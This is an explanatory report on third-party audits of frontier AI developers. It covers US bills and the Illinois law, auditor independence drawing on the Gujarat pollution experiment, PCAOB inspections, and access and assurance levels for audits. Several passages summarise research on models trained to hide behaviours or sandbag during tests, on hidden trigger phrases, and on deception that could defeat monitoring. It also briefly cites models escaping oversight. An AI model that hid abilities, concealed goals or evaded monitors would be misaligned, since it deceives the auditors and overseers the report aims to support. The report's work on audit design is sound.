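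A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this assessment would be ongoing and cover the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. The document also describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went 100 days without a required compliance audit could owe up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

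The verifier would have to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard tests safety directly, unlike a check on whether the company kept its promises, but it is extremely hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test could reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

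Like any total score, the definition also lets large benefits to some people offset a severe risk to others. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would avoid this, though verifiers would still have to estimate that probability.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two proposals from early December and finds it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

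The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, is weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, an auditor might find serious weaknesses that the government could not act on because no catastrophe was imminent.

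### The White House accord

Under the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. This omission will matter soon, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers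 until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a year before the Illinois duty begins.

| Law, bill or agreement | Who examines | What they judge | Status or start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party the developer hires | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | From 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | The model's risks, in tests | In use; voluntary |
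| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | A third party the developer hires | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Bill; a year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | The government | Whether a model may be released | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Advanced models, under a new federal evaluation scheme | Discussion draft |
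| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Whether internal controls work | Voluntary; hire by 31 December 2026 |

### The case for compulsory audits

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate that groups as different as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. The signatories wrote that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They pointed to incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, and accused companies of not being fully open about loss of control over unreleased models.

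New York's hiring audits support this argument, because several employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A frontier developer with a bad result would have at least as much reason to withhold it. If audits are voluntary, the companies that most need one can also refuse to be audited.

The coalition's letter goes further than the Illinois law because it also calls on the government to set the safety standards. The signatories don't trust companies to write the rules, and the Illinois audit checks a developer against its own framework, so the developer still writes most of them. The signatories would probably regard passing that audit as necessary but far from enough.

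The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on several of these laws, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that audit large companies. It argues that these firms stake their reputations on their work, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it had approved Enron's accounts. But Andersen's reputation was at stake for years and it approved the accounts anyway, and investors had lost their money by the time the firm collapsed.

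Some of the largest developers also support compulsory audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). In September 2026 OpenAI also endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The two companies may sincerely want outside checks, but they may also prefer an audit of their own promises to something stricter, such as the release licences in the MONITOR Act. Cooley lists more ordinary advantages for developers, including reassuring customers and finding weaknesses before a regulator does.

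### The case against

Critics object that lawmakers are acting before the science is ready. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but researchers with no such interest share part of its concern. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment but says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

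This objection is much stronger against some audits than others. An auditor does not need a mature science of AI to find that a manager signed off on a release three days late, or that a company skipped a test it had promised. Illinois could reasonably require that kind of audit now, although it reveals the least about whether a model is safe. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be much more exposed to the objection, because judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk does need better science.

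Legislators face what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may allow serious harm to happen first. Compliance audits are a sensible way to start because they produce evidence about how companies behave and what auditors can check. But a state that required only compliance audits could get years of clean reports about frameworks that were too weak from the beginning.

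Opponents also complain about a patchwork of state laws. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also prefers uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The problem looks manageable for audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent or stricter audits and meets the state's other conditions. One good audit could also serve several states if their criteria overlap, as those of California, New York and Illinois largely do.

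Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest developers. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an audit, and the revenue thresholds exempt small firms. However, the thresholds are based on a company's size and don't account for how dangerous its model is. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model as capable as its larger rivals' without being required to have an audit in Illinois.

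## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors. Listed companies also hire the accountants who audit them, but regulators have added safeguards in response to a long history of problems. AI auditing has few of these safeguards so far.

### Who could do the work

The assurance professionals whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that an AI auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. Few organisations have all three, and the main candidates have different weaknesses:

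| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on records and internal controls, weaker on testing models | Formal rules, but clients pay and may also buy consulting | Very large | None of their own |
| Security assessors | Strong on networks and data theft, weaker on model behaviour | Clients pay | Large | None of their own |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Strong on model behaviour, less experienced with company-wide audits | Often rely on donations, but need developers' goodwill | Dozens of staff each | None of their own |
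| Government institutes | Strong on models and national security | Free of clients, but open to political pressure | Over 100 technical staff in the UK, far fewer elsewhere | Depend on the law; many test by agreement |
| Academics | Deep but narrow | Usually no client, though some have company funding | Many people with little time | None of their own |

A team could combine these strengths. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. According to Desai, AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and the company AIUC already offer an examination of a firm's security controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

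Of the possible auditors, only a government institute could easily be given powers to demand documents and enter premises. But a government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or may be in a dispute with one of them, so charging no fee doesn't make the institute neutral.

### When the auditee picks and pays

A developer can get a lenient audit without bribing anyone. Suppose two audit firms compete for a yearly contract worth $3 million. One is known for rerunning a developer's tests, and the other for accepting the developer's results. The developer can choose the second because it is cheaper and quicker, and both firms will learn that leniency wins contracts.

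The EU's Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor still knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. It has more to lose if it also sells the company other services. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so a critical opinion would have put about $52 million a year at risk. Desai gives a similar example for AI, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them.

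Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI, and the arithmetic supports their doubt. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%, but there may not be that many frontier developers to audit.

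An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and may therefore soften their findings or leave some out. A non-profit that published a damning report might lose early access to the next model, and with it the work its donors support. That risk could influence the non-profit even if the developer made no threat. A legal right of access would help here, but changing who pays would not.

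Groves and colleagues define "third party" more strictly than ISO does. They class a reviewer who has a contract with the auditee as a second party, so most of the audits described as third-party in the new laws would not qualify.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 industrial plants, most of them in textiles. Each plant was supposed to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator.

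The existing system's rules included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

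The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
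- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also took measurements that the auditors did not expect at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

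The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had been randomly assigned. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

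About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

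Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The researchers attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave mainly the worst polluters reason to fear an honest audit. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

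The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment could not show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. Auditors also benefit from a reputation for leniency when plants choose them, even with some checks. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

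Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in the choice. Plants still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed.

### From 473 factories to a few AI companies

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but in an AI audit an accuracy bonus would suit test results much better than opinions. A pollution reading has a right answer, which a second team can find by measuring the same chimney. A second team could likewise rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model and compare the scores. Other parts of an AI audit, such as deciding whether a head of safety has real authority, require judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree about them. If auditors lost pay whenever they disagreed with the second team, they would learn to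 write whatever that team was likely to write.

Random assignment would also work differently with so few companies. If only four firms could audit six developers, everyone would soon know which firm was the most lenient, and some developers would be assigned to it by chance. But the firm would gain no extra work by being lenient, so random assignment would still remove the incentive that matters. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at a frontier developer.

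Large audit firms might also have more to lose from a scandal than a small firm in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better reasons to protect their reputations, but say recent US history suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight.

The result on penalties may be the most important one for AI. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant, whereas the penalty for a large developer's first violation in Illinois is at most $1 million. More honest auditors would give the public more accurate information, but a penalty that small gives developers little reason to change.

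### Changing who chooses and who pays

A regulator could copy Gujarat by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning auditors from an approved list. The fee would be small for the industry, since 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. Assigning auditors at random would be safer than letting officials choose, since officials could send a harsh auditor to a company that had annoyed the government. Developers would probably object to sharing secrets with a firm that also audits their rivals. The regulator could let each developer reject an auditor once, with reasons, and still assign the replacement itself.

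Brundage and colleagues list insurers as another possible payer, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This works best for ordinary losses, since an insurer whose payout is capped at $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $1 trillion. It therefore has little reason to pay for a close look at the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

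Rotation is a milder remedy: the developer still chooses its auditor but has to change auditors every few years. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. US rules instead require the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, so the firm keeps its income from the client. The old system in Gujarat suggests that rotating firms isn't enough either, because an auditor who must leave one plant after three years can still use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

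### Personal ties

Auditors may also go easy on people they used to work with or hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit. Both rules are harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and own shares in it, which can be difficult to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit, but not lead it.

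An auditor with no ties to a company can develop them on the job. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors with a desk at the company and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends.

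Embedded auditors would still see things that visitors miss. US regulators already place staff inside nuclear power plants and the most important banks. The danger would be smaller if embedded auditors were replaced every year or two and colleagues who never visit the company reviewed their conclusions, though some knowledge would be lost.

### Accreditation

A developer or regulator choosing an auditor needs a way to tell who is competent. Groves and colleagues distinguish the certification of individual professionals from accreditation, in which an official body checks an organisation that does assurance work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supports accreditation by setting requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These include requirements for the competence of the bodies' auditors.

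Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is weak evidence that a firm can test a frontier model. A firm could be excellent at checking policies, responsibilities and reviews but have nobody who can tell whether a model is hiding its hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate programme for frontier auditors, with a basic level and endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Groves and colleagues also recommend separate tracks for different specialties, though their interviewees disagreed about who should run the certification.

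State registers, such as the one California plans, could make accredited firms easier to find and to remove. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, though not competent ones who have a reason to audit badly.

### Liability and legal protection

Liability for careless work gives auditors a reason to be careful, but the sums in AI are so large that it could also frighten good auditors away. Suppose a firm earns $3 million for an audit, reports a serious weakness in good faith, and the developer's market value falls by $10 billion. A lawsuit could ruin the firm even if the firm won. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it.

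They suggest a "safe harbour" that would legally protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith, follow established practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. A sensible rule would protect an auditor from legal action by a developer that dislikes an honest finding, but not by people who relied on a report the auditor knew to be false.

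Researchers who test models without an invitation need protection even more, because a test can break a developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Deb Raji, one of the researchers behind the internal audit process designed at Google, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers facing auditors. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover tests of software security and need to be extended to tests for problems such as bias and harmful output. Even without new legislation, developers can promise in writing not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

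### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. The board sets standards for auditors of public companies, reviews their completed audits and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

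The most widely used measure of the PCAOB's findings is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rates for the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and, for 2025, from Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

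| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with too little evidence | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms did worse. The rate for all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. In 2025, the rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the two next-largest firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

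Two decades of inspection have not made poor audits rare. But a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, cautions that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspections also appear to have made companies' figures more believable to investors, who reacted more strongly to earnings news after the inspections began.

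The fall to 8% in 2025 could be very good news or a sign that the inspectors have become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the fall was due to chance. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB.

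Audit firms can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, and the law keeps those challenges secret. The blog post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits this is speculation. Figures from other countries support this suspicion slightly. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. The figures cover more firms and come from different inspectors, so the Big Four's American offices may really have improved while others did not.

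Designers of an AI oversight body can learn from this uncertainty, whichever explanation is right. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and members appointed by more than one government. These measures would make it harder for a single administration to take control. The body should also publish which draft findings it dropped and why, with secrets removed. Otherwise the public would again be unable to tell whether audits had improved or inspections had weakened.

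### Too few auditors

Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois law requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist". That is only a slight exaggeration. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

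Whether there are enough auditors depends on how thorough the audits are. Suppose a company-wide audit takes 20 people six months, or ten person-years. Auditing ten developers once a year would take 100 person-years, about a third of the capacity of a field of 300 people who already have other work. Brundage and colleagues think existing experts could provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

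The shortage of qualified auditors weakens several remedies. Cooling-off periods exclude some of the best-qualified people, rotating auditors requires several capable firms, and repeating part of an audit takes a second team. Developers can also use the shortage as an excuse to skip the outside tests in the EU's code of practice.

Training academics is one way to get more auditors quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills and could use the income. Accounting firms could supply staff to read records and interview managers, so that the scarce specialists could test models. A regulator could also begin with the few developers whose models are most dangerous. If it required thorough audits of everyone at once, it would probably get many hasty audits by firms chosen mainly because they were available.

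## What the auditor needs to see and how much assurance it buys

A skilled and independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows them only part of the evidence. Suppose the imaginary developer lets an auditor question its newest model for a week, and every request for help with a cyberattack gets a refusal. The auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, has it but declines to use it, or never received the requests because a filter blocked them. The company may also have a more capable model that it hasn't mentioned.

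### What to ask for

Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of information that would answer such questions, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The main ones are:

| What the auditor asks for | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Several versions of the model, including one without safety training | What could the model do if someone got round its safeguards? |
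| Control over the filters on inputs and outputs | Does the model refuse, or does a filter stop it? |
| The model's internals | Does the model have knowledge or habits that its answers don't reveal? |
| Training data and logs | What could the model have learned, and had it seen the test questions? |
| Records of computing use | Has the company trained a large model without telling the auditor? |
| Full reports of internal tests | Did the company publish only its best results? |
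| Incident files | Which safeguards have failed before, and did anyone fix them? |
| Minutes, release checklists and other decision records | Who approved the release, and what did they know? |
| Interviews with staff | Do people follow the written procedures? |

The auditor also needs time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or find out why a test failed. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

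### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor sees all the internals, including the weights and the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input).

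Writers define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count training a model further on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper, Kolt and colleagues count it as white-box in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, recommends shared definitions in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Until those exist, an audit report should list what the auditor was able to do.

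Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, mainly because nobody can try every input. A model might behave well until it receives one particular phrase, which an auditor is unlikely to type by chance. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the model separately from its filters.

Deeper access helps with some of this. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90), but an auditor who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. With white-box access, the auditor can also compute, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. An auditor who can train the model on a few new examples can bring back harmful abilities that its safety training had only suppressed.

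Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could hardly have traced this material to its source by querying a finished model.

There is a case for starting with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

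White-box tools have had mixed results in experiments since 2024. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to them. They then gave an AI agent various tools and up to ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool was a black-box one, which raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages of text for the audited model to continue. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but helped little or not at all with the harder ones. One white-box tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

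These results don't show that a chat window is enough, because the best tool bypassed the chat format, which ordinary users usually can't do. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had found, so a human expert might have learned more from the white-box tools. Their value also varies with the target. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find planted racial biases, but one made age biases harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the tools may work differently on behaviours that arise naturally than on the planted behaviours used in such experiments.

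Being able to train the model looks more useful, but it isn't conclusive either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. A second team classified only one of the five correctly when it could see the models' internals, and two when it could also train them. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, which made them look as if they had been hiding ability.

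Casper and colleagues were right that an auditor needs access to more than a model's outputs. At present, training the model and reading the company's records are better reasons for deeper access than interpreting the model's internals.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Even excellent access to one system doesn't prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges the whole company from a part. They describe four kinds, and note that auditors are drawn to whatever is easiest to examine rather than whatever is riskiest. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a developer's public assistant is safe:

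- The auditor may have examined the wrong system. The developer might also run a version with weaker filters for one large customer, and criminals might gain access to that one.
- The developer may change the settings. If it later lets the assistant read web pages, attackers can hide instructions for the assistant in them.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. One program can read private files but not send anything, and another can send emails but not read private files. If the developer connects them, they can leak the files.
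- The company may have secured the wrong boundary. The assistant's login system might be excellent while a stolen staff password opens the server that holds the weights.

To catch these errors, the auditor needs a full list of the company's models, automatic alerts when settings change, tests of the assembled system and a security check that goes beyond the product. Few audits include all four, so readers need to know how much each one could have missed.

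### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The readiness column gives their January 2026 estimates. For the higher levels, they assumed substantial investment.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What could escape | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus output probabilities; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, some red-teaming, key interviews | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate deception | Already possible |
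| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents, sample logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Rerunning some company tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Errors in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
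| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; full access for several separate teams | Surprise inspections, tests of hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor looks for errors and assumes that the company isn't lying. AAL-2 can expose carelessness wherever the auditor looks, but a determined company could hide things elsewhere. At AAL-3, only very elaborate deception should succeed. AAL-4 is meant to catch even that, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

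Computing records show how the levels differ. Suppose a developer says it has trained no models other than those on its list. At AAL-1, the auditor would largely take its word. An auditor at a higher level could compare the company's hardware with its logs. If the company has 100,000 chips, they can provide 876 million chip-hours a year (100,000 × 8,760). If the logs account for 800 million, the missing 76 million would be enough to run 30,000 chips for about 105 days, which could be a major training run. The gap might also be repairs and idle time, so the auditor would need maintenance records to tell. A dishonest company could falsify the logs too, so the upper levels call for records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

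Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

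The levels are useful mainly because they stop a company from presenting three weeks of tests as an assessment of the whole company. But they rank audits by what auditors do, and there have been too few audits to show how often each kind leads to a wrong conclusion. An audit can also fall between levels, such as when a company gives white-box access for only two weeks. It would be safest to grade such an audit by its weakest feature.

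### The companies' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices among the frontier developers in this industry body. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show that they can protect secrets before they get any. It is particularly concerned about model weights and training data.

Some of the risks of giving auditors access are real. If an auditor lost a copy of the weights, a rival or a hostile government could get a model that was very expensive to develop. Detailed reports on safeguards could help people defeat them. Researchers have shown how to work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities, so even grey-box access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.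 But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk here, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

Incident files and logs can contain users' medical questions or business plans, and privacy law restricts who may see some of this data. The company can remove names and share only a sample, but the auditor should choose the sample because the company could otherwise leave out the worst cases.

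The Forum also mentions the time and computing power needed to repeat tests, and the scarcity of experts. Soder and Oueslati argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) that the largest developers can easily afford the fee. But a month's delay to a release could cost them far more, so they have more reason to object to long audits than to expensive ones. An auditor could reduce the delay by examining the company's procedures before the model is ready.

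The main problem with "minimum necessary" is that the company usually decides what is necessary. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current access arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation when the company and the auditor disagree. If the company still refuses without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. The company would then have to weigh keeping each secret against getting a worse report.

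### Reading rooms, split teams and remote access

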